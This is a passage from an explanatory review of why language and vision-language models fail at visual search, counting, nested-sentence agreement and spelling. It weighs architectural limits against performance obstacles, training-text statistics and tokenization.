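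Psychologists have long used searches of this kind to study human vision. People find a red letter among black letters in about the same time however many black letters there are. If they have to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts, every extra letter slows them down. The usual explanation is that people register colours and shapes across the whole scene at once, but have to attend to objects one at a time to know which colour goes with which shape. When they don't have time to do that, they sometimes report a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle. The binding problem is the problem of keeping track of which features belong to which object.

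In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of search to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the easy version, the models had to say whether a picture of red circles also contained a green one. In the hard version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each picture had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the pictures contained the target. Each version used 1,000 pictures, plus another 1,000 with three-dimensional objects. All four models were perfect at the easy version, however many circles there were. In the hard version, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and got much worse as the number rose.

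Crowding alone can't explain this, because the easy pictures were just as crowded. Campbell and colleagues blame the way the models represent objects. A network could have a separate code for every combination, such as "green L", but eight colours and eight shapes would then take 64 codes. Having one code for each colour and one for each shape takes only 16, and lets the network apply what it learns about green to objects of any shape.

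With shared codes, a network processing the whole picture at once may lose the information about which colour belongs to which shape. In the extreme case, it would represent only a list of the features present somewhere in the picture. A green circle among red circles adds green to that list, but a green L among red Ls and green Ts adds nothing because green and L are already on it.

The same explanation makes predictions about other tasks. When counting, the models were accurate for up to about five objects and much worse from six on. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when the objects were identical, as we would expect if objects with overlapping codes interfere with each other. Models that generate images had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

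Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe pictures of 8 to 15 objects, and counted what they call feature triplets, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. A model that mixes up the features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors on pictures with more triplets. In a final test, the researchers split a picture puzzle into separate images, which should reduce the confusion. GPT-4V named all the objects' features correctly in 85% of puzzles when it saw a single image, and in 100% when it saw several.

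Someone who knew only the training data could have predicted some of these failures, but not all of them. Small numbers are more common than large ones in text, which might explain why models fail at larger counts. Captions also seldom depend on which of fifty letters is green, so training rarely rewards models for learning such distinctions. But the frequency of numbers in text can't explain why models count varied objects better than identical ones. The frequency of answers can't explain the search results either, since "true" and "false" were correct equally often.

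The models were told to describe each object before answering, which weakens the comparison with human vision when people have to answer at a glance. These descriptions may also be another reason the models found identical objects hard to count. Describing twelve red circles one by one produces a very repetitive list, and Wen and colleagues found that language models lose their place in repetitive text even without a picture.

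### Later experiments

Other groups have found the same basic pattern. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, report that advanced models can pick out a target by colour or size alone, however many other objects there are, but have trouble when the target is defined by a combination of features. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested models on geometry, counting and mental rotation, and found that they were less accurate on the problems that took people longer.

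Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with people in *Human-Like Attention?*. They showed the same pictures, with 4 to 256 objects, to 1,250 people and to three small Google models that answered without reasoning first. The models made errors on fewer than 5% of searches for a target with a unique colour, but on 40–50% of the harder searches for a combination of features, which is close to guessing. The kinds of search that were harder for people were mostly harder for the models too (rank correlation 0.82).

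However, some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit the binding explanation less well. When the models looked for a plain yellow square among textured yellow squares, they missed about half of the targets in the largest displays, even though a single feature set the target apart. So a model can fail at visual search without confusing combinations of features. The models also nearly always answered "present" in some hard searches and "absent" in others, whereas people took longer and usually answered correctly when there was no target.

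The researchers also added blue circles to a search for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. This made the task harder for the models but easier for people, probably because people could ignore everything blue and check the shapes of what was left. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model answering in one pass cannot filter the picture and then look again.

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested newer and larger models. The table gives their accuracy at finding a red T in displays of 32 letters, where guessing would give 50%.

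| Model | Among black Ts | Among red Ls and black Ts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% |

The failure that Campbell and colleagues found has therefore almost disappeared from the best models, at least at this size, though it may still show up as extra effort. In the hard search, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each added letter when the target was present and about three more when it was absent, while in the easy search its token use stayed flat. The order was reversed in the human data that Wick used for comparison, where each extra item added about 9 milliseconds when the target was present and 26 when it was absent, because people have to check more of the display before they can rule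 a target out.

Wick also found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 counted letters almost perfectly, but the displays had at most four letters to count. The models Campbell and colleagues tested could already count that many, so Wick's result doesn't show whether newer models can count beyond six.

To find out what causes the errors, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model whose weights are public. They showed it single coloured letters and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair. Letters that shared one feature, such as colour, had partly similar vectors. If the network had a separate code for every combination, a red T would be no more similar to a red L than to a blue H. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with what shared codes predict and at 0.63 with what separate codes predict.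 In crowded pictures, the model's attention also went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model to answer immediately and another to list the objects one at a time, with each one's coordinates, shape and colour, before answering. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects. When the test pictures contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the copy that listed the objects still did well. For counting, the researchers trained both copies on pictures with up to 10 objects. On larger numbers, the copy that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy, while the other still counted well.

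These results support the view that the models confuse objects when they process them together. The same network stopped making these errors after further training, so the problem was fixable. The training data had shaped the shared codes, and the fixed amount of processing in one forward pass made those codes hard to use in crowded scenes. Writing down the objects one by one gave the network more passes. A network can therefore have a real, correctly identified internal limit that its architecture doesn't impose.

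### Many mechanisms for one failure

Reasoning from failures is risky because different inner systems can fail in the same way. Lieder and Griffiths accept that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Fleig-Goldstein makes the same point about astronomy, where many combinations of mass and position for Neptune would have explained the motion of Uranus. In visual search, Zhang and colleagues note that a system that inspects all objects at once with limited capacity can produce the same rise in search times that psychologists once took as a sign that people inspect objects one by one.

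Neuropsychologists have argued about this problem for decades, because they try to learn how healthy minds work from the failures of people with brain damage. Some patients can read familiar words aloud but not made-up ones, while others can read made-up words but mispronounce irregular ones such as "yacht". Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If patients only ever lost the ability to read made-up words, the reason might just be that made-up words are harder to read. Because each ability can fail without the other, it is more plausible that they depend on different parts of the mind.

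In the 1980s the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out what researchers assume when they infer the mind's normal structure from the effects of brain damage. They assume that healthy people share the same basic mental organization, that damage can affect one part of it while others go on working, and that the damaged mind is the normal one with something missing rather than one that has reorganized. In 1994 the philosopher Clark Glymour analysed which mental designs researchers could tell apart from patterns of failure. He found that this depends heavily on what they assume beforehand about the possible designs. A year later the psychologist David Plaut showed that damage to a single artificial neural network could produce a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impaired concrete words more than abstract ones and damage in another place did the reverse, although the network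 had no separate module for either.

Some of these assumptions are safer for language models than for patients. All copies of a model are identical, and an overloaded model has not reorganized itself as a damaged brain might. But different models may work differently. Wick asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to find a black T among black Ls, and both were nearly always right. When there was no T among 32 letters, GPT-5.5 used 422 reasoning tokens on average, while Claude used three or four in displays of any size. A researcher who had seen only GPT-5.5 might have wrongly concluded that models, including Claude, have to search step by step.

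Defenders of the method can reply that a single failure seldom identifies a mechanism, but several together can rule out many. Two results, for example, count against poor visual resolution as the reason a model confuses small letters in a crowded picture. Wick blurred the pictures until the letters were smears a few pixels wide, and both models still found the target. Poor resolution also wouldn't explain why models count identical objects less accurately than varied ones.

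The better reply is that researchers can look inside a network and change it. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models track objects by location, and traced binding errors to failures of this tracking. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo, a model trained to point. They replaced the attention pattern for one object in its list with the pattern for a later one, and the model continued from the later object, skipping those in between. This is much stronger evidence of a step-by-step search than any pattern of errors. However, researchers can get such evidence only from models whose weights they can inspect, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5.5 or Claude.

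### Whether the explanation could be wrong

A second objection is that researchers who can add limits freely can describe any behaviour as the best a limited system could do. Critics had already complained that rational analysis lets theorists invent an environment to fit the data, and theorists could invent limits in the same way. Icard, for instance, infers the effort of keeping a second grouping in mind from the behaviour that this effort is supposed to explain. Lieder and Griffiths also let researchers stop refining a model while people still differ substantially from it, as long as the researchers have made reasonable attempts to get the limits right.

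Independent measurements of the limits would solve this problem, but they are hard to make. *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis* (2020), a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, points out that even the simplest behaviour depends on most of the mind, so studying one component alone is difficult.

Fleig-Goldstein answers that a new limit should improve predictions in cases other than the one that suggested it. He admits that nobody has yet shown this for the costs in the categorization example. Anderson describes researchers who did something similar. They measured how precisely people could move in simple tasks and used those measurements to predict differences in how the same people played a fast video game. Because the researchers had already measured the limit, they couldn't adjust it to fit the game.

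Once researchers have specified people's limits, the assumption that people perform as well as those limits allow can also fail. Lieder and Griffiths cite work in which people judging which way a set of dots is moving collect more evidence than the best strategy requires. Fleig-Goldstein writes that limits found by this method may still hold if the assumption of optimality is abandoned. Similarly, astronomers found Neptune using Newton's theory, and the discovery still held after Einstein's theory replaced Newton's.

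Simon's criterion, that the same few limits should recur across very different tasks, makes it even harder to invent limits as needed. The binding explanation partly meets this criterion, since it accounted for the 2024 models' errors in search, counting, description and picture puzzles. It also led Campbell and colleagues to predict that simply training models on crowded pictures would harm their ability to generalize, and that a way of attending to objects one at a time would work better. Experiments by Haputhanthri and colleagues two years later largely matched these predictions, although several of the same researchers worked on both studies.

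But the size of the limit varies, whereas Simon's seven chunks are roughly stable. Counting broke down at about six objects, while search got worse gradually, and two newer models could search among 32 letters with hardly any errors. This looks more like a weakness of one generation of models than a fixed limit of the transformer. The newer models' designs and training data are secret, so outsiders can't tell which of the two made the difference.

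## The view that most failures are errors of performance, not limits of ability

A vision model that confused coloured letters stopped doing so after further training, although its architecture stayed the same. Other failures disappear without training when researchers reword the question or add a few examples to the prompt. Some psychologists and philosophers think such failures are common and that researchers often mistake an obstacle in the test for a limit of the model.

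### What speakers know and what they manage to do

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction behind this view in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with a sentence much like this one:

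"Sherry yelped when the dog that the cat Jay's son fed scratched barked."

Someone who hears "The dog that the cat that Jay's son fed scratched barked, and Sherry yelped" will probably lose track before "barked". On paper, the same person can work out that Jay's son fed the cat, the cat scratched the dog, the dog barked, and Sherry yelped. They already knew how to handle "The dog that the cat scratched barked", and the longer sentence uses the same rules, so they lacked only the memory to follow it by ear. By contrast, someone who speaks only English won't understand a Mandarin sentence however long they look at it.

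Chomsky wanted a theory of what speakers know about their language, so he described an ideal speaker who never runs out of memory or gets distracted. English grammar lets speakers put clauses inside clauses without limit. On his account, someone who knows the rules has the competence for all the resulting sentences, including ones too long for anybody to say.

Psychologists use the distinction to study minds that can't explain themselves. Babies who drop their toys may not know that things fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists measured babies' gaze instead and found that they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating one surprised them.

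### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone argues that researchers should take the same care when they compare machines with humans. Before treating a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability, they should put both under the same constraints or, where that isn't possible, adapt the test to each. His evidence comes from image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures.

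Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier call a cat a dog. Human eyes blur such fine detail, so people never receive it. The classifier's error therefore doesn't prove, as some researchers thought, that these networks process images completely differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. These changes gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who glimpsed the picture called it a dog too.

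Classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so one might call a patch of meaningless stripes a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same pictures and made them choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

Another comparison had to use different pictures for people and networks. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs down to the smallest patch that people could recognize. With any smaller patch, people's accuracy collapsed, while classifiers' accuracy fell gradually. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

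One difference between people and networks remained after all of these checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the pictures favoured people. Firestone accepts this as a real difference between people and those networks, which are much older than today's models and have a different design.

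Firestone mainly wants to know whether machines resemble people. Whether a failure comes from the architecture is a separate question, because a network could fail exactly as people do and still do so because of a limit in its design. But his method of changing one constraint at a time and checking whether the failure remains applies to both questions.

### Nested sentences again

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". For each verb, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct and incorrect forms.

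The models hardly ever got the inner verb wrong without the words "near the cabinets". When the researchers added them, all four models did worse than chance on one type of sentence, in which a singular subject stands between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". They still did better than chance on the outer verb, even though it was further from its subject.

An older type of network, the recurrent network, had failed in a similar way for a known reason. It reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Only a handful of its units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural, so researchers predicted that it could not track two subjects at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) confirmed that it could handle only one level of nesting. People also made more errors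 on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers share the recurrent network's shortcoming, although they didn't know what mechanism transformers use.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the comparison with people was uneven, because the people had received instructions, practice examples and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. He repeated the test on two versions of DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences in the prompt.

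According to the summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), with two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the people had been given.

Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), found that even trained people seemed to score close to chance the first few times they saw the hardest sentences. So the original study had compared models that had no preparation with people who had already practised.

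Chinchilla is also larger and newer than GPT-2, which might explain some of the improvement. Size alone probably doesn't, because GPT-3 is larger than either version of Chinchilla and did no better than chance on the same type of sentence without examples. Two example sentences seem too few to teach a model how agreement works in nested clauses, so they more likely drew on an ability the models already had. Even if the examples did teach the models something new, they did so without changing the network's weights or architecture, so the gap was fixable.

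The training task may explain why examples help so much. People make agreement errors in long sentences, so the training text contains them, and even a perfect predictor of that text would give some probability to the wrong verb. A few correct sentences in the prompt are evidence that the writer is careful, which should lower that probability. Human errors in the training text could explain some of the network's errors, but probably not cases where it gives the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one.

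Limited memory is a much less likely explanation for models' failures than for people's. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that language models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. If so, models should struggle with different sentences than people do. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and models on seven difficult structures. The order of difficulty was more like people's in larger models, but garden-path sentences stood out as harder for models. These sentences lead the reader into a wrong interpretation early on, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". They are often short, so a lack of memory is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

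### When the test is harder than the task

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) draws a prediction about language models from research on children. A young child may know the answer but fail because the test also requires them to understand an odd question or hold back a first response. An older child can cope with these extra demands. If language models are similar, extra demands should harm weaker models' performance more than that of stronger ones.

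Hu and Frank tested this on 13 models from five families, all trained only to predict text and ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested four abilities, each in two ways.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
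| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next | Read off the probability of the actual word |
| Recognizing grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one of the problems with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people would say the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

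For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured accuracy *p* on a scale of log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and defined the demand gap as

log odds on the less demanding test − log odds on the more demanding test

For example, a small model that scored 60% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one would have a gap of about 1.8 in log odds, while a large model that scored 90% and 80% would have a gap of about 0.8. For word prediction, the gap was the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

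The gap shrank significantly as models got larger for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the problems with a tempting answer. For the Pythia models, the gap stayed roughly constant on several tests, perhaps because they were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the model showed the ability earlier on the less demanding test.

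Guessing could account for part of the gap in the tests that involve writing an answer. A model that knows nothing would get half of its two-way choices right but almost never write the right answer by luck, so it would show a large gap without having any hidden ability. This is a real concern for the problems with a tempting answer, where small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one but gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither, so it is hard to say they understood the problem.

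The grammar test avoids this difficulty because both versions are a choice between two sentences, but its result was the weakest of the three. The Pythia and OLMo models barely beat chance when asked directly. Hu and Frank's method also requires exact probabilities for chosen text, so they could not apply it to models that companies offer only as a service.

Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical, and found low accuracy and a tendency to say yes. In response, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models gave to correct and incorrect versions of the same sentences. The models were nearly perfect on most constructions. The exception was clauses nested inside each other, and people were close to chance on those too.

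Dentella's group replied that this comparison is unfair because nobody can read probabilities out of a person's head. That objection is reasonable when ranking models against people, but it has less force when asking what the network has learned, because a model that reliably gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability must be distinguishing the two somehow. Reporting this distinction in answer to a question is a further ability, which a model trained only to predict text may lack.

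### A bias in how people judge failures

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply Chomsky's distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds had memorized the answer, but they seldom ask whether something other than a lack of ability caused a failure. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight. To avoid assuming that models "know" things, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.

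Some of the obstacles are extra demands like those Hu and Frank studied. Webb and colleagues had found that language models could match or beat average people at letter analogies, such as changing MNO the way ABC changes to ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled version requires counting along the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet.

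Models can also fail because processes inside them interfere with each other. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method that worked for any pair of numbers, but it still gave wrong answers to new problems until later in training, because answers it had memorized earlier interfered with the method.

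Millière and Rathkopf also describe an opposite mistake, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. Someone makes this mistake by dismissing a network's success because it doesn't reach the answer as a person would. A network with a general method for addition would be competent at it, however strange the method looked to us, but one that had memorized a huge table of sums would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

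People can also overestimate human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against that inflated standard. In Lampinen's reanalysis, for example, the people who seemed to handle nested sentences well had been close to chance at first.

### Simon's partial support

Simon agreed with much of this. He believed that only a few features of the human mind intrinsically limit thinking, and that people learn everything else and can improve it by finding better methods. He even said that research on learned techniques belongs to sociology rather than psychology, because it shows what people happen to pick up in a particular society. Similarly, when a language model uses a poor strategy, we may learn something about its training text but little about its architecture.

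Simon thought people need about eight seconds to store a new chunk, but experts can add information to a pattern they have already learned in a second or two. For example, a chess master who recognizes a standard opening already knows where about a dozen of the pieces are.

Simon and Chomsky were interested in different parts of the mind, though. Chomsky set memory limits aside to study what speakers know. Simon wanted to find those limits, so he set aside the strategies people learn. Chomsky would say that failing to follow the sentence about Sherry shows little about a person's grammar, but Simon would treat it as useful evidence about short-term memory. So an error of performance may still reveal how the system is built.

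### Whether a claim of competence could be wrong

The most serious objection to this view is that, if competence means what a system can do under ideal conditions, its defenders can excuse any failure by saying the conditions weren't ideal. If a model failed every version of a test, they could say that nobody had found the right prompt yet, and no result could prove them wrong.

Defenders can answer this only by naming the condition that got in the way and predicting that the system will succeed once researchers remove it. Firestone describes a case where such a prediction failed. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This made it much more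 likely that he lacked the ability itself, although Firestone admits that an even more accommodating test might one day show otherwise.

Lampinen's claim met this standard. He named a specific condition, the lack of examples, and the models succeeded once he supplied them. Hu and Frank also made a testable prediction that the gap would shrink as models grew, and in one of their four tests it did not shrink significantly.

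But removing an obstacle must not amount to doing the task for the model. Letting a model run code replaces the ability being tested if the test is about counting, but may only remove an obstacle if the test is about analogies. Defenders of this view therefore need to say beforehand which ability they mean, and ideally show that the obstacle also causes errors in other tasks. Language models do make counting errors when no analogy is involved, which gives some support to Webb and colleagues' explanation. There is a similar dispute over whether reasoning models fail at long puzzles or just run out of room to write the solution.

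Researchers do not yet have a precise rule for what counts as an obstacle. Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a task demand is informal. Millière and Rathkopf suggest a causal rule, in which a demand is separate from the ability if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. This is a better rule, but researchers can apply it only to networks they can inspect, after they have worked out how the network succeeds.

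Critics who insist that every success is just memorization can't be proved wrong either, unless they say which new problems the model should fail.

### Competence in a network with a fixed number of steps

Chomsky's ideal speaker has unlimited memory. A transformer, however, has a fixed number of layers, and it isn't obvious what a transformer without that limit would be.

The idea of competence can apply to a machine with limits, depending on how the machine gets its answers. Suppose two pocket calculators have eight-digit displays. One adds column by column and carries, while the other looks up every answer in an enormous stored table. Neither can add ten-digit numbers. An engineer could extend the first by adding two more copies of the circuit that adds each column, so we can reasonably say that it has a general method of addition and lacks only room. The lookup table contains no general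 method to extend.

This view is hard to apply to a single forward pass through a transformer. Every layer normally has its own weights, so a network that works through thirty steps in thirty layers may have learned each step separately. Those weights don't determine what a thirty-first layer would do. A version with unlimited layers would be a different network, and we can't say what the existing one would do if it had them.

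The idealization makes more sense when a network can reuse its weights. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that repeats part of its internal processing as many times as the user chooses. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled in a missing word in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". It had learned nothing in between, so the first, wrong answer came from too little computation. Chain of thought also lets a model reuse its weights, with written text carrying the intermediate results.

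Millière and Rathkopf treat the limited forward pass as an obstacle that can hide a model's competence. That is fair if the question is what the model can do when it can write out intermediate steps. But when the model has to answer in a single pass, its number of layers is an architectural limit that no prompt can remove. So whether a failure reflects an architectural limit or a fixable gap depends on whether we are describing one pass or the whole model with room to write out its steps.

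Researchers who make a claim about a language model's competence have to state how much computation the model is allowed. GPT-4 scored higher on shift ciphers when it wrote out its steps, and that score is the better guide to what it could do with working space. Its score of zero on most shifts without written steps is better evidence of what it could do in a few forward passes.

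## Spelling and number errors: the tokenizer or the training text?

A shift cipher moves letters one at a time, but GPT-4 reads text as tokens, many of which stand for several letters. McCoy and colleagues accept that this may have made their cipher tests harder. They write that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 encode the spelling of their tokens, but that this information may be harder for the models to use than if the input listed every character.

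People often blame the tokenizer when a chatbot says that "strawberry" has two r's or gets a long addition wrong. The training text could also be a cause, because people rarely write down how many r's a word contains.

### How a tokenizer cuts up text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with a list of single characters and a large sample of text. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the sample, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and joins the pair wherever it occurs. It repeats these steps until the list reaches a length that the developers chose in advance.

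Suppose the sample has only seven words: "berry" three times, "her" twice, and "merry" and "dry" once each.

| Round | Most common pair | Occurrences | "berry" is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | b, e, r, r, y |
| 1 | e + r | 6 | b, er, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 5 | b, er, ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 4 | b, erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 3 | berry |

After four rounds, "berry" is a single token, while "merry" is still two, "m" and "erry". The tokenizer processes new words by making the same joins in the same order, so "cherry" becomes "c", "h" and "erry".

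Tokenizers typically cut "strawberry" into st, raw and berry, according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). The network receives only the tokens' numbers. For example, GPT-3 received "mayonnaise" with a space in front as 743, 6415, 786, according to the LessWrong post *The "spelling miracle"*.

GPT-3's tokenizer treated numbers like any other text, with haphazard results. For example, 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every number of up to three digits its own token, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left. The model therefore receives 1234567 as 123|456|7, whereas a person adding commas would start from the right and write 1,234,567.

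This matters for addition because a digit's value depends on how far it is from the right-hand end. Here is one of Singh and Strouse's problems, cut both ways:

```
From the left      From the right

  830|208|0           8|302|080
+ 352|945|6         + 3|529|456
-----------         -----------
 118|315|36          11|831|536
```

On the right, each token of the answer covers the same columns as the tokens above it, so the network can add 080 to 456, then 302 to 529, then 8 to 3. On the left, the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its tokens cover different columns from theirs. Adding 830 to 352 gives 1182. The first three digits, 118, form the first token of the answer, but the 2 belongs to the next token and still needs a carry from the columns to its right.

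### What the tokenizer hides

The puzzle is that a tokenizer doesn't lose any information. If we join the tokens back together, we get exactly the original text. The probability of a text doesn't depend on how we cut it up either. For "strawberry" it is

P(st) × P(raw, given st) × P(berry, given straw)

and if every estimate is exactly right, this equals the product of ten probabilities for the ten letters. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove a general version of this. If training always produced a perfect predictor, adding a token to the tokenizer's list would have no effect on the probability of the characters it stands for. A perfect predictor would also spell correctly, since some of the training text spells words out and it would have to predict those letters.

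But a network that learns from limited text is worse off than a perfect predictor. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so the network can learn which letters token 786 stands for only from text that connects the two, such as typos, acronyms and spelled-out words. A network that read the same text letter by letter would receive the spelling of every word as input.

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) argue that such text is scarce because readers can already see the letters. They compare spelling to common-sense facts, which people also rarely state.

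If the statistics of the training text cause the errors, wrong answers should tend towards answers that are common in that text, as they did in McCoy and colleagues' counting tests, and a network that reads single letters should make similar mistakes. If the tokenizer causes them, mistakes should follow the boundaries between tokens and disappear when researchers separate the letters or use a network without a tokenizer.

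### Models can spell

Models learn more about spelling than the tokenizer explanation might suggest. McCoy and colleagues concluded that all five models they tested robustly encode the spelling of their tokens. In an earlier test covering about 60% of its token list, GPT-3 spelled about 85% of the tokens correctly.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested how well four open models with around 7 billion parameters spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber, the weakest model, spelled 59% perfectly.

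To locate this knowledge, Hiraoka and Inui trained small classifiers to predict a token's letters from the vectors inside each network. Using the token's vector before any layer had processed it, the classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but did worse on each later letter. Those later letters became easy to detect only in deeper layers, after accuracy rose suddenly. In Llama 3, this rise came a little before the halfway point. Some of this is expected, because a network that is about to write a letter must represent it by the last layer. But the results suggest that the network has to reconstruct most of a word's spelling, which takes up some of its layers. This could be why models that can spell a word often can't identify the letter in a given position.

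Cosma and colleagues studied how networks learn spelling. They made up vocabularies, each consisting of random strings of the same length, and trained small transformers on 19 tasks. Twelve of these involved letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence or writing it backwards. The networks made no progress on the letter tasks for a long time and then improved suddenly. This improvement came later when the vocabulary had more tokens or longer ones.

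The researchers found that the delay grew roughly with

√(number of tokens × letters per token)

so doubling the vocabulary should delay learning by about 41%. When they went from 8,192 tokens to 16,384, their largest ordinary network took 110,000 training steps instead of 81,000, a rise of 36%, and a medium-sized one took 260,000 instead of 180,000, a rise of 44%.

They then kept the training tasks the same but added a small module that lets the network look up the letters in each token. With 8,192 tokens, the smallest ordinary network had not learned the letter tasks after 750,000 steps, but with the module it learned them in 77,000. An ordinary network with 15 times as many parameters took about as long as the small one with the module.

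The result was similar on Wikipedia sentences with two real tokenizers, where the ordinary network never learned how its tokens were spelled during training. So the tokenizer caused most of the delay. But the larger networks learned the made-up vocabulary without help, so the delay was not an architectural limit.

### Counting the letters

Spelling a word is only the first step in counting its letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters, and GPT-4o performed best.

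| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter occur? | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48% | 66% |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 44% | 65% |
| Where does this letter last occur? | 32% | 63% |

Uzan and Pinter tested which properties of a word correlated with wrong answers. When the models counted a letter, accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (an average correlation of −0.05). It fell more clearly as the correct count rose (−0.31). When the questions were about a letter's position, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. In GPT-4o, this was the strongest correlation they measured, at about −0.25.

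The position result fits the tokenizer explanation, since a longer token leaves out more information about letter order. The counting result is harder to interpret. It could be explained by small numbers being more common in text than large ones, but keeping count of four letters may also be harder than keeping count of one. The weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause, because every word in the test had been tokenized. If a model can't access the letters inside tokens, splitting a word into two tokens instead of one may not help much.

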